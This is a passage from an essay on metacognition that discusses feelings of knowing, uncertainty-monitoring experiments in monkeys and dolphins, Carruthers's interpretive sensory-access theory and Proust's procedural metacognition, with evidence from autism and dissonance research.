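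Because the feeling is conscious, a person can also decide not to act on it. If the woman remembers seeing "Burkina Faso" in a headline five minutes ago, she may conclude that this is why the question sounds familiar and stop trusting the feeling. Koriat and Levy-Sadot think that an unconscious influence on behavior would not give her that choice. They allow that monitoring might sometimes be unconscious throughout, as their commentators had proposed. But they doubt that whenever familiar words lead someone to choose one way of answering over another, the words must also give her a new unconscious belief.

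The evidence about control shows less than the comparison with depth would if that comparison were sound. A feeling that starts or stops a search controls other cognition, as attention does, but need not be about that cognition. The fact that the feeling is conscious does not show that it is about cognition either, since people have conscious feelings about many things besides their minds. Koriat's claim that these judgments are higher-order therefore depends on his description of what people infer.

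### An inference that need not mention knowledge

That description can be challenged. Koriat denies that people reason, "Information is coming to mind easily, so I must be able to retrieve the answer later". The unconscious rule might instead turn a large amount of retrieved material directly into a high rating and a longer search. Such a process would fit all the results with the letters without any step that represented the person as knowing something. Psychologists call its product a "feeling of knowing" because it predicts what people know, but it could do that without representing their knowledge, just as a barometer predicts storms without representing them.

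The comparison with vision does not remove this difficulty. We have good reason to say that vision represents distance, because people use what they see to reach, jump and throw, and they correct themselves when they misjudge. Koriat has shown that people also act on the feeling of knowing, but continuing a search or volunteering an answer makes as much sense for someone who thinks "I can get this one" as for someone who thinks "I know this".

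The ratings don't help to choose between these thoughts either. In 1993, Koriat wrote that people infer how likely it is that the answer "is retained in memory and will be recognized or retrieved in the future". This combines the chance that the answer is in memory with the chance of recognizing or retrieving it later, and the two can differ. When his participants rated their chances of success on a test, some may have been thinking about their memories and others about the test.

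Information-based judgments are easier to interpret. Someone who says "I ought to know this, I spent a whole week on it" explicitly credits herself with knowledge. But Koriat finds these judgments the least distinctive. He and Levy-Sadot remark that such reasoning may be no different from predicting which football team will win, and Koriat doubts that metacognition would have attracted so much attention if it involved nothing more. He is interested instead in the feeling, which draws on cues from a person's own processing but whose content is much harder to establish.

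On Koriat's theory, familiarity is only a cue, so a judgment based on it need not be about it. But the theory gives no positive evidence that the judgment is about knowledge. Imagine two women who both recall the O, give a rating of 70% and search for another ten seconds. One thinks the name is in her memory, while the other has no thought about her memory and expects only that the search will succeed. Koriat could explain both ratings equally well, and predict equally well when each would be wrong.

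## The view that cue-based judgments are first-order heuristics

On the view that cue-based judgments are first-order heuristics, the woman who recalls the O and simply expects her search to succeed is the normal case. A familiar question or a fragment of a name raises her estimate of how likely the search is to succeed, and she acts on that estimate without considering what she knows.

The weak form of the view is that we can explain cue-based judgments without assuming that people have thoughts about their own mental states. The strong form is that such judgments never involve those thoughts. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false, because people don't always use the simplest method that would work. For example, a child who says that seven and five make twelve could have counted on her fingers, but she may have remembered the answer.

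Philosophers and psychologists have mostly argued about this in connection with animals, which can decline a difficult test but can't say why they did.

### Dolphins and monkeys that decline a test

J. David Smith's group ran its first experiment of this kind in 1995, with a bottlenose dolphin, as Smith et al. (2019) recount. The dolphin gave one response to a 2,100 Hz tone and another to any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response let it escape the trial. It used this third response mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest to tell apart from the 2,100 Hz tone. The group later found a similar pattern when macaques judged lines and dot patterns.

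An animal might learn to do this without monitoring anything in itself, by treating "almost 2,100 Hz" as a third kind of tone, for which escaping brings the most reward. Robert Hampton avoided this problem in 2001 by making monkeys decide before they saw the test. Two rhesus macaques each saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among four. On most trials, the monkey first chose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less appealing food pellet. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test.

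*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* reports that after longer waits, the macaques did worse on the test and declined it more often. When they could decline the test but took it, they stayed accurate even after a long wait.

The forced trials matter because they show how accurate a monkey would be if it declined at random. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among the four. If it must take every test, it will be right 70% of the time, by the same calculation as for the woman's list of four cities. Declining at random would leave its accuracy at 70%, whereas declining whenever it had forgotten would raise it to 100%. If the monkey is more accurate on the tests it chooses to take than on the forced ones, its choice to decline therefore depends on something related to its memory.

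Other experiments have extended the finding. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, macaques judged the order in which they had seen two pictures. They declined more tests when few other pictures had come between the two, which made the order harder to judge. Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys answer first and then bet on their answers. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while another gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers.

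### Explaining the choice without thoughts about memory

Carruthers proposes that Hampton's monkeys followed the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen earlier", where X is whatever the remembered image shows. A monkey with a vivid image of a parrot can apply the rule, but one that has lost the image has nothing to put in place of X, so it declines the test.

However, a picture had appeared on the screen in every ordinary trial, whether the wait was long or short. The trials differed in whether the monkeys still remembered the picture, so they could not have told good trials from bad ones by any fact about the screen. One might conclude that they were responding to the memory itself.

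Carruthers and Williams agree that the monkey's choice depended on having a memory, but they deny that this made the choice about the memory. In their view, acting differently with a memory than without it is simply what it is to have or lack one. They are right that dependence isn't enough. Someone who goes to the door because she hears the bell would have stayed put if she hadn't heard it, but she is thinking about the door, not about her hearing. But the monkey also has to get from an image of a parrot to a decision about a test it hasn't seen. They explain this step by an estimate of success. The monkey knows that its task is to touch the matching picture, and with the image in mind, it expects to manage this.

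Carruthers explains the line and dot tasks with a similar estimate. He proposed a "gatekeeper" in 2008, but the account he later developed with J. Brendan Ritchie relies on feelings instead. When the animal sees a borderline pattern, it imagines pressing the key for "dense". It has learned how the task works, so it expects the press to fail, and this gives it a bad feeling about that key. It feels the same about the key for "sparse". Skipping the trial arouses no such feeling, so it seems the best option. The animal is uncertain, and this makes it skip, but it doesn't have to notice its uncertainty.

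This account led to a successful prediction about capuchins, which had failed to skip difficult trials as macaques do. Some researchers thought that capuchins lacked metacognition. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that they might just mind risk less, since an animal that guesses between two options still wins half the time. Carruthers and Williams report that capuchins began to skip sensibly when Beran and his collaborators gave them six options, so that a guess would succeed only one time in six. Their earlier failure is therefore no longer a reason to think that capuchins lack thoughts about their uncertainty, and the new result doesn't show that they lack them either.

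Monkeys that don't know where food is will look before they choose, which suggests to some researchers that the monkeys know they are ignorant. Carruthers and Williams attribute the looking to a kind of curiosity directed at a question about the world, such as *where the food is*. On their account, the curiosity starts when a search of memory fails and ends when the monkey finds the food. They point out that pigeons will accept less food to learn a few seconds early whether any is coming, though few people credit pigeons with thoughts about their own knowledge.

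### What people say about their choices

People who take the same tests as monkeys usually explain their choices in mental terms, saying that they skipped a trial because they felt uncertain, or took a test because they could recall the picture. Smith's group counts these reports as evidence for a metacognitive explanation, especially since people and macaques skip trials in much the same pattern.

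Carruthers suggests that people may think about their own minds only when they give these reports, as he says of their reports of searching their memory. A person who says "if I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test" may only have followed the rule about X. When asked why she did so, she interprets her behavior as she would anyone else's, and correctly says that she remembered the picture. Carruthers and Williams add that even if she was aware of being uncertain when she skipped a trial, the awareness may not have caused her to skip it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts led them to act.

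This is a good reason to distrust such reports as evidence of what caused the choice. But it doesn't show that they are false, and people could hardly give them without thinking about their minds, at least while giving them.

### Parsimony

Comparative psychologists often follow a rule from the nineteenth-century psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan against crediting an animal with a higher ability when a lower one would explain its behavior. The rule favors first-order explanations. But simplicity can also be an argument for higher-order ones. If people skip trials because they are aware of their uncertainty, and macaques behave the same way, it would be simpler to explain both alike. Carruthers and Williams accept that one explanation should cover both species, but they choose the first-order one.

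A critic could object that this view needs a different explanation for each experiment: an image for the memory test, a bad feeling for the dots experiment and a question for the hidden-food experiment. An ability to monitor one's own knowledge would explain all three. Defenders of the view can answer that animals need memory, feelings and curiosity anyway, so these explanations don't require a new ability. This is a fair answer, but it becomes less convincing each time a new experiment requires a new combination of these explanations.

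Carruthers and Williams also argue from evolution. They would expect people to be much better at metacognition if it were old enough for monkeys to share it. But human metacognition is only weakly accurate, develops late in childhood and varies between cultures. They consider the objection that exact arithmetic also develops late, even though many animals have a rough sense of number. They reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, whereas our ancestors have always had to learn from one another.

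The argument from weak accuracy is not very persuasive. If Koriat is right, people are only as accurate as their cues allow, and a long evolutionary history would not make a misleading cue reliable. Parsimony can support only the weak form of the view, because it gives us a reason not to assume thoughts about one's own states when we can explain a judgment without them, but no evidence that they are absent.

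### A test with autistic participants

In his comment on Smith's work, Carruthers made a prediction that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested. If skipping difficult trials is a first-order decision, people who find it hard to work out what others are thinking, including many autistic people, should do it as sensibly as anyone else. But if stated confidence depends on thinking about minds, their confidence should be a poorer guide to their performance than other people's.

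Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019) later tested this in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, with 21 autistic adults and 22 other adults of similar age and intelligence. In one task, people picked the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. They won 10 pence for a right answer, lost 10 pence for a wrong one, and could click an arrow to skip the trial at no cost. In the other task, they always had to pick, and then clicked "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?"

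Both groups tended to skip the harder trials, and they did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. The autistic adults' confidence was less accurate, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Scores on mindreading tests accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in the accuracy of people's confidence, but less than 1% of the variation in skipping. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.12.

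These results fit the prediction, but the skipping task was an insensitive measure. Someone with a probability *q* of being right would win 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 pence on average by answering. A blind guess would break even on average, so unless people were running out of time, skipping could not raise their expected winnings. On average, the autistic group skipped about four of the 60 trials and the other group about eight. Scores that depend on so few choices are noisy, which tends to hide correlations. With 43 participants, a true correlation of 0.4 would also be just about compatible with the result.

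*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) made the two tasks much more alike. The researchers asked 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents to pick the lighter of two blue patches or the denser of two patterns. In a betting version, the children then chose between one shape that won or lost them 30 points and another that won or lost them 10. In a confidence version, they again answered "Are you confident?", and "yes" and "no" carried the same stakes as the two shapes. The researchers scored how well the second response separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the child could tell the patches or patterns apart. A score of 1 means the child's second response used all the information behind the first.

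The autistic children averaged 0.51 for confidence, compared with 1.45 for the other children. For betting, they averaged 1.04, compared with 0.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How well the children bet did not correlate with how accurate their confidence was.

In another experiment with 160 adults, half the participants also had to listen to short phrases and name the speaker's state of mind. The extra task cut the average confidence score from 1.52 to 0.02, while the betting score fell from 1.33 to 1.08, which was not a significant drop. In a follow-up, judging whether the speaker was male or female did not significantly reduce the confidence score.

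The fall to 0.02 exaggerates the decline, because the score is a ratio and some individual values were extreme. Without the division by performance on the first choice, the average for confidence fell from 1.76 to 1.13. On this measure, people who judged the speaker's sex from ordinary sentences scored about as low, at 1.14, while those who heard the words in reverse order scored 1.43. Nicholson and colleagues had suspected that ordinary sentences might set off mindreading automatically, but the 1.14 could also have arisen because any distracting speech makes it harder to answer questions about confidence.

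The evidence from autism is mixed as well. Carpenter and Williams (2022), in *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, pooled 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 typically developing people. They found a moderate reduction in metacognitive accuracy among autistic people overall, but it varied between studies and was small in adults. They included only verbal judgments, not skipping or betting. By contrast, in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, autistic people were worse at mentally rotating shapes but better at judging their own performance. *Enhanced metacognition in autism when perceptual decisions rely solely on sensory evidence*, which covers three experiments with 145 participants, also reports an autistic advantage.

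Researchers have tested Carruthers's prediction and found the dissociation more than once, but the impairment in stated confidence seems to depend on the task. Nicholson and colleagues also say they have not shown that macaques lack metacognition. People can evidently skip trials sensibly even when they are worse at judging their confidence, which is enough to support the weak form of the view.

### Monkeys and people both use cues

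Smith and his colleagues replied to their commentators in 2003 by stressing that many agreed the animals were making high-level decisions that simple learned associations could not explain. They took this agreement as support for animal metacognition, but were more cautious about full self-awareness. However, Carruthers also rejects the associative explanations, and a sophisticated decision can still be about dots rather than the animal's own mental state.

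Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, criticized the animal experiments for not doing enough to distinguish monitoring from control. The students in their own research rated their confidence and also decided whether to volunteer an answer, whereas a monkey that skips a trial shows only its decision. The capuchins that wouldn't skip may have judged their chances as well as macaques do but not cared enough about losing.

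According to *Knowing Ourselves Together*, inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys can change how well the animals' responses track their own accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. This suggests a second-order computation, which evaluates the first decision partly from other evidence. But the paper adds that such a process could be automatic and learned from rewards. Its output might be no more than an estimate that the choice will be rewarded.

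Nate Kornell raised another difficulty in 2014. Researchers had generally assumed that a metacognitive monkey assesses how strong its memory is, but on Koriat's theory, even people can't do that. If a monkey bets high because an image came to mind quickly, a critic can't call the bet non-metacognitive merely because it was based on a cue, since human feelings of knowing would then be non-metacognitive too.

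This parity argument is sound, but it doesn't favor either side. One can accept that monkeys and people both use cues and conclude that both are metacognitive, or that neither is. It also doesn't address Carruthers's argument, which is based not on the use of cues but on the claim that a first-order process would be enough to explain the behavior. For example, Nicholson and colleagues suggest that an easy choice slightly improves people's mood, which makes them more willing to take a risk and so makes the higher bet attractive. They distinguish the ease of a process from awareness that it is easy, and count only the awareness as metacognitive. The same ease could therefore lead one person to bet high without that awareness and another to think "I'm sure of this one".

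Kornell proposed looking for the cues that animals use, and Smith's group welcomed more attention to the animals' errors. A trick that made monkeys bet high on wrong answers would reveal the cue they were using, much as wrong letters did in Koriat's experiments. But it would not show whether the monkeys were thinking about their memory or about the next reward.

Many comparative psychologists still favor a richer interpretation. Hampton (2019) holds that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, finds strong evidence that rhesus macaques can accurately monitor some of their memories. Carruthers can accept that finding if "monitor" means that the macaques' choices track what they remember.

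### Signals of ignorance and effort

Carruthers has since accepted that some animals represent their own mental states in a limited way. He and Williams now distinguish model-based metacognition, which involves at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, in which a creature represents one of its own states or processes without such a model. They still deny that skipping and betting are evidence of the model-based kind. They reject two possible examples of the model-free kind but defend two others.

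One concerns mental effort. Many animals can decide whether to concentrate on something, and Carruthers and Williams think the animals do so by assessing a signal whose size represents how heavily they are using their capacity for attention and control. The other concerns curiosity and failed searches of memory, which Carruthers and Williams think involve a representation with the content *unknown*. In 2019, they had said that the states behind such searches are sensitive to ignorance but don't represent it.

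The second example is relevant to the woman who can't recall the capital of Burkina Faso. Her failed search might produce a signal that the answer is unknown, even if she never thinks of knowing as a state of mind. Such a signal could be higher-order without being metarepresentation, because it would not represent her state as a mental one. But the signal may not be about her, since *unknown* could describe either her or the question. Her 70% is ambiguous in the same way. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* goes further and proposes that most animals implicitly represent properties of their own cognitive processes and use these representations to control those processes.

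### Why the strong form does not follow

The first-order explanations make the weak form plausible for skipping, betting and searching. The strong form would require showing that no judgment from cues ever involves a thought about one's own state. But Carruthers, the leading advocate of first-order explanations, accepts that a judgment can be based on cues and still be higher-order. Carruthers classes people's reports of their feelings of knowing and degrees of confidence as metarepresentational, and Nicholson and colleagues note that people often base such judgments on how easily they process something.

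The experiment with children also counts against the strong form. Clicking "yes" carried the same stakes as clicking the high-risk shape, and the children had judged the same kinds of patches. If "yes" had been just another way to bet, the autistic children should not have done worse on only one version.

A defender of the strong form could reply that the word "confident" caused the difference. A child who isn't sure what it means might answer erratically, even if her estimate is a first-order estimate about the patches. That explanation is less likely for the university students, who presumably knew the word and still became less accurate when they had to interpret voices at the same time. Distraction might account for some of that effect, so the evidence against the strong form is only moderate, but the animal experiments provide no evidence for it.

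The defender could also apply the first-order account only to the estimate the woman makes before she puts it into words. Her sense that she will succeed may be first-order, and she may think about her knowledge only when someone asks about it. This would explain her decision to search for another ten seconds. But suppose a friend asks whether she knows the capital, and she says she is 70% sure that she does. A purely first-order account would have to explain how she answered a question about what she knows without using the idea of knowing.

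## Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory

Carruthers thinks that when the friend asks the woman whether she knows the capital of Burkina Faso, she finds out much as the friend would, by interpreting the evidence. On his interpretive sensory-access theory, people learn about their own beliefs, decisions and other attitudes by turning their mindreading ability on themselves. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers compared this theory with three rivals that allow for some introspection of attitudes. He defended it at length in his 2011 book, *The Opacity of Mind*.

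### How the theory works

Carruthers starts from global workspace theory, a common account of how parts of the mind share information. As Peters (2014) explains in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, the theory describes the mind as a set of specialized systems connected to a shared workspace. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, including the systems for memory and decision making. Carruthers holds that only contents in sensory form, such as sights, sounds, inner speech, mental images and feelings, can enter. A belief can't enter by itself, but it can cause a sentence of inner speech that enters.

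The mindreading faculty is one of the systems that receive these contents. It interprets them using the same unspoken principles that it applies to other people. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers gives the examples that seeing leads to knowing and that choice reflects preference. The interpretation is quick and unconscious, so the person notices only the resulting belief about their own attitude.

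The friend's question sets off a search of the woman's memory. It brings up the sound of an O, an image of a map and a feeling that the name is close, all of which enter the workspace. Her mindreading faculty might then apply the principle that people who can produce part of a name usually know the rest. She comes to believe that she knows the capital. The friend could have used the same principle when he heard her mutter about the O, but he had less evidence.

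Carruthers accepts that some self-knowledge doesn't require interpretation. People can introspect perceptions and images, so the woman doesn't have to interpret anything to know that she is imagining an O. Peters notes that Carruthers also makes exceptions for judgments that are part of perception, such as seeing something as a car, and for some desires and emotions. But the feeling that the name is close isn't yet a thought about knowledge, since Carruthers says that such cues have no metacognitive content until the mindreading faculty interprets them, for example as a sign that one is confident.

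On Carruthers's theory, people interpret themselves all the time. He suggests that they don't notice because the mindreading faculty relies on two shortcuts: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she isn't, she isn't. When another person's remark is ambiguous or possibly insincere, we stop to consider what he meant, but with our own inner speech, the shortcuts lead us to accept the first interpretation. That interpretation is usually right about the meaning of the words, because the concepts that produced the sentence are still active when we interpret it. For example, someone who says "bank" to herself while thinking about money won't wonder whether she meant a riverbank.

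Carruthers believes that these shortcuts explain why thinkers in so many cultures have taken self-knowledge to be direct. The philosopher Dominic Murphy, who shares his doubts about introspection, isn't sure the assumption is so widespread. He points out that people often ask each other, "Is that really what you want?" Carruthers replies that people who ask this are questioning the other person's sincerity, and says that the experts he consulted on ancient Chinese and Indian philosophy found broadly the same assumption there. Either way, a feeling of directness is weak evidence against the theory, because fast, unconscious interpretation would also feel direct.

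### Inferred and still higher-order

On Carruthers's theory, a person infers what she thinks from cues, but her conclusion is still about her own mind. Koriat's account left it unclear whether the unconscious inference ever represents the woman as knowing something. Carruthers assigns the inference to a faculty for attributing knowledge, beliefs and wishes. Nobody doubts that the friend's conclusion, "she knows it", is about a mind. If the same faculty reaches "I know it" in the same way, that conclusion is also about a mind.

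Another of Carruthers's commentators, Fuller, questioned whether the same faculty interprets both oneself and other people, because people interpret themselves using their own inner speech, images and bodily sensations, and have no such access to anyone else's. Carruthers answers that the subject of a faculty's conclusions matters more than the kind of evidence it receives. People and most animals can estimate how many things there are, whether they see a group of objects, hear a series of sounds or feel a series of finger taps, and we don't credit them with three separate number faculties. The comparison also suggests how a judgment can be about something quite unlike its cues, since an estimate based on finger taps is still about a number.

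However, the woman's judgment is higher-order on this theory only if it came from her mindreading faculty. If the O only raised an estimate of her chance of picking the right city, which she then reported as 70%, she has not attributed any knowledge to herself. The theory shows that an inferred judgment can be higher-order, but not that every judgment from cues is.

Carruthers's theory may also leave room for higher-order states that people don't infer. Peters distinguishes having access to an attitude from knowing that one has it. To know that she believes something, a person has to classify her state as a belief. But she might be aware of the state without classifying it, through a thought that amounts to "I am in *that*". The theory covers only thoughts that classify the state, although Carruthers sees no independent reason to believe in a second mechanism that produces the other kind.

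The theory also fits Carruthers's first-order account of animals, in which a bad feeling can lead a monkey to skip a trial. A person can skip a trial for the same reason, but her mindreading faculty can also treat the feeling as evidence that she is uncertain.

Carruthers can't easily give up his first-order account of animals. He claims that people can think about their own attitudes only through mindreading. As Couchman and colleagues stress, if a species that can't read minds had such thoughts, that would count heavily against his theory. This gives him a motive to prefer first-order explanations, but their merit depends on how well they fit the animals' behavior.

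### Essays that argue against the writer's own view

The main example in Carruthers's 2011 essay comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenter leads some to think they have little choice, for example by stressing that they have already agreed to take part. The others sign a statement that they are writing the essay freely. All the students then answer questions about tuition fees.

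According to Carruthers, only the students who think they chose freely report a changed attitude. They may express weak opposition or even some support, although their arguments are typically no better than the other group's. The students feel bad after writing such an essay, and the feeling fades once they report an attitude closer to what they wrote. When experimenters offer several ways to feel better, students take whichever comes first. If they are first asked how important tuition fees are, they say the issue hardly matters and then report as much opposition as ever.

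On Carruthers's reading, a student's mindreading faculty first judges that she has freely done something bad, and this makes her feel bad. When she sees the questionnaire, she imagines giving various answers and chooses the one that feels right. She hears herself say that she doesn't mind an increase, and her mindreading faculty takes this at face value, as it would if someone else had said it. She now has a false belief about what she believes. If she had been directly aware of her opposition to the increase, she would have known that she was lying, and that should have made her feel worse.

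Jordi Fernandez objected that people don't check their own mood to work out what a stranger believes. The experiments might therefore reveal a bias that affects only judgments about oneself, which would suggest that people use a different method for themselves. Carruthers replied that the student's bad feeling influences what she says, and that she then interprets her own words as she would anyone else's. On his account, she doesn't treat the feeling itself as evidence of what she believes.

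Murphy's simpler explanation is that the students really change their minds. They begin by opposing the increase, end up opposing it less, and report their new belief correctly. They are wrong only about what caused the change. Carruthers had argued that there is no plausible mechanism by which asking about a belief would produce a new one. Murphy answered that there may be no *rational* mechanism, but people change their minds for irrational reasons all the time.

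Carruthers countered that students don't change their attitude before anyone asks about it, since they will use another way of feeling better if one is offered first. So Murphy would have to say that the question, combined with the right kind of bad feeling, erases one belief and creates another. Carruthers finds this mysterious, whereas psychologists already have evidence that people choose between actions by how they feel when they imagine them.

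This reply depends on details from small experiments. The essay studies that Carruthers cites for the bad feeling and for the choice of the first remedy averaged between about 10 and 24 participants per condition, according to the sample sizes listed in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on the basic result. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At nearly all of the laboratories, researchers told students that a university committee was considering a large increase in tuition fees. Some students had to write arguments for the increase. Others were asked to write them but told that the choice was completely up to them, and they signed a form saying they understood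 the task. A third group also chose freely but wrote about other topics that future committees might investigate.

The students who chose freely felt freer to refuse, averaging 6.50 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.44 for those with little choice. But the two groups' attitudes to the increase were almost identical, averaging 2.60 and 2.66, where 9 meant strong agreement. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Two earlier meta-analyses had estimated effects of 0.51 and 0.81. Students who had argued for the increase did oppose it less than those who had written about other topics.

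Critics objected that 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so the students with little choice may still have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that in nine earlier studies, participants in the low-choice group felt even freer, and researchers still took the results to support dissonance theory. The team thinks its findings raise serious doubts about this kind of experiment, but doesn't claim to have refuted the theory.

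The new result weakens Carruthers's argument considerably. His argument requires that students change their reports because they feel responsible for having done something bad, and his evidence for this was the difference between free and forced essays. Students still shift after arguing for the fee increase, but Murphy's explanation fits that effect at least as well. Someone who spends five minutes listing reasons for higher fees may find a few convincing, and would then be right to report less opposition.

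Carruthers never relied on these experiments alone. Peters mentions studies in which people's posture or head movements affected the attitudes they reported, apparently because they were interpreting their own bodies. Such studies also have to rule out a real change of mind, since nodding might make someone actually agree, not just think that she does.

### Six predictions

Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, reviews how the theory fared in the decade after Carruthers introduced it and lists six predictions that set it apart from its rivals.

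| Prediction | Evidence that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People do not attribute an attitude to themselves without a sensory cue. | In a small pilot study, people resting in a scanner reported no fewer sensory cues than usual. | Some people report thoughts that involve no words or images. |
| Children become able to attribute a mental state to themselves and to others at the same time. | In verbal tests, children recognize their own and other people's false beliefs at about four. | Infants of 12 and 18 months respond to their own uncertainty. |
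| Disorders impair both abilities together, and both depend on the same brain regions. | Autistic adults had difficulty both with detecting lies and with judging their confidence. | One patient denied intending his left hand's inappropriate movements but claimed to intend his right hand's. |
| Without training, people monitor their attitudes unreliably and control them only indirectly. | People found it hard to concentrate on their own thoughts, and some preferred mild electric shocks. | People might know their attitudes directly even if they can't control them directly. |
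| Cues that would mislead people about others also mislead them about themselves. | People sometimes accept a decision they did not make as their own. | A wish to give good reasons for one's attitudes might explain some of these errors. |
| An animal can attribute a mental state to itself if, and only if, it can attribute that state to others. | First-order processes can explain how monkeys skip trials and seek information. | Great apes have passed tests of others' false beliefs, but nobody has shown that they recognize their own. |

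Rimkevičius concludes that the theory remains empirically adequate because there is a reasonable answer to every challenge so far. This is a lenient standard. For example, he suggests that the infants were influenced by their uncertainty without thinking about it, as Carruthers says of monkeys. This answer is plausible, but it does not support the prediction about children. Rimkevičius admits that the patient with the two hands is a hard case, but replies that rival theories would also have trouble explaining it.

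The apes are the hardest case for him. In one experiment, they helped a person in a way that seemed to take the person's false belief into account. If they can attribute false beliefs to others, the sixth prediction implies that they can also attribute them to themselves. Rimkevičius responds that the core of the prediction is only that self-attribution should not evolve *before* mindreading, and that a species might need time to apply its mindreading to itself. This response gives up the claim that a species able to attribute false beliefs to others can also attribute them to itself, but it keeps the claim about which evolves first, which matters for the dispute over monkeys and which the apes do not contradict.

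He considered the autism research the most significant new support. That support now looks weaker, given the mixed results of later autism studies.

The fifth prediction is the one most directly about judgments of knowledge. The wrong letters that raised students' ratings in Koriat's experiment would also have misled an observer who knew only how many letters a student had recalled. Carruthers would expect this, but so would someone who thinks the ratings were first-order estimates of success.

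### Saying "I believe" without a thought about belief

Fernandez also asked how people can know what they believe when they have done nothing that needs interpreting. He knows, for example, that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, though he has presumably never acted on this belief and may never have put it into words before.

Carruthers replied that a person can *say* what she believes without interpreting herself first. If someone asks whether she believes there are clowns on Jupiter, she consults her memory about whether there are any. Her memory supplies the answer, or enough information to work it out at once, and this goes to the systems that produce speech. They can express it as "There are no clowns on Jupiter" or, since the question was about her beliefs, they may produce "I believe there are no clowns on Jupiter". She comes to believe that she has this belief when she hears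 what she has said, not before she speaks.

Murphy thought the role of memory showed that people can learn their own beliefs without mindreading. Carruthers answered that "a report of a belief is an action" and not a piece of knowledge. He asked how the person could have known about her belief before she spoke. If she learned of it afterwards, by understanding her own words, then she used her mindreading faculty after all.

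It follows that a correct self-report need not come from a higher-order state. Suppose the woman does remember the name, and her friend asks, "Do you know the capital?" She might ask herself what the capital is, get "Ouagadougou" from her memory and say, "Yes, I know it." Her statement is a true one about her own knowledge, but the state that led her to make it could have been only about a city. She needs to understand the word "know" to see what her friend is asking, but she can answer without examining her own knowledge.

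This partly explains how a first-order state could underlie her answer when she can't recall the name. However, Carruthers's explanation works best when someone recalls an answer, and she has recalled only an O. Her situation is closer to another of Fernandez's examples, which Carruthers did not discuss in his reply. Fernandez knows that he has no belief about whether the number of stars is even, although he has no answer to put into words and no reason to act as if the number were even or odd. Carruthers could say that a failed search leads directly to the words "I don't know". To get from an O to "I'm 70% sure that I know it", the woman would need a further step. She might estimate her chance of picking the right city and express it in terms of her friend's question, or she might interpret the O as a sign that she knows the name.

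Nicholson and colleagues had adults interpret voices while they stated their confidence or placed bets. Keeping their mindreading busy in this way harmed their stated confidence much more than their betting. This favors the interpretive account, because the difference should not have been so large if people could simply put a first-order estimate into words, though distraction may explain part of it.

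Even if the woman's answer begins as a first-order estimate, she may have a higher-order belief a moment later. She hears herself say she is 70% sure she knows the capital, and she has no reason to doubt what she said. On Carruthers's theory, her mindreading faculty then attributes that degree of confidence to her, just as her friend does when he hears her.

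## Procedural metacognition: self-monitoring without thoughts about thoughts

Before the woman says that she is 70% sure, she has a feeling that the name is close. Carruthers thinks this feeling has nothing to do with knowledge until her mindreading faculty interprets it. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, holds that such a feeling already evaluates the woman's own thinking, even if she never thinks of herself as knowing or remembering anything. If Proust is right, the feeling could be something between an estimate about capitals and the thought "I know this".

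### Evaluating a search without looking at what it finds

Proust defines metacognition as monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity, meaning any activity that aims at information, such as trying to remember a name. In what Proust calls procedural metacognition, people do this through feelings that arise from cues they don't notice, as in Koriat's theory. One such cue is fluency, or how easily the activity goes. A creature could have these feelings without any concept of memory or belief.

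In the Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?*, Proust considers someone who can't retrieve a name but feels that she knows it. Proust thinks this person's brain predicts success from features of the search, such as how quickly it gets going. On this view, the person neither has direct access to what is in her memory nor infers it. Proust calls this the "vehicle theory" because the cues belong to the brain activity that carries a thought, not to the thought's content. Similarly, an engineer can tell from the crackle on a telephone line that a call is about to drop, without following the conversation.

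Proust denies that the feelings are metarepresentations mainly because a feeling of fluency doesn't represent what a person believes, whereas the thought "I believe that Ouagadougou is the capital" has to. Proust writes that the evaluations in Koriat's experiments, "although they bear on first-order states, do not refer to them". She also points out that feelings come in degrees and can be pleasant or unpleasant, so an animal can weigh them against hunger or risk when it decides what to do.

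Nagel reports a further argument from Proust's 2013 book on metacognition. People respond to fluency in much the same way whether they are perceiving, remembering or learning, even where it misleads them. Proust argues that they wouldn't if the feeling of fluency represented one particular kind of mental state. But the feeling could be about whatever process produced it without specifying what kind of process it was, just as a warning light can indicate engine trouble without indicating which part has failed.

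### Infants and rats

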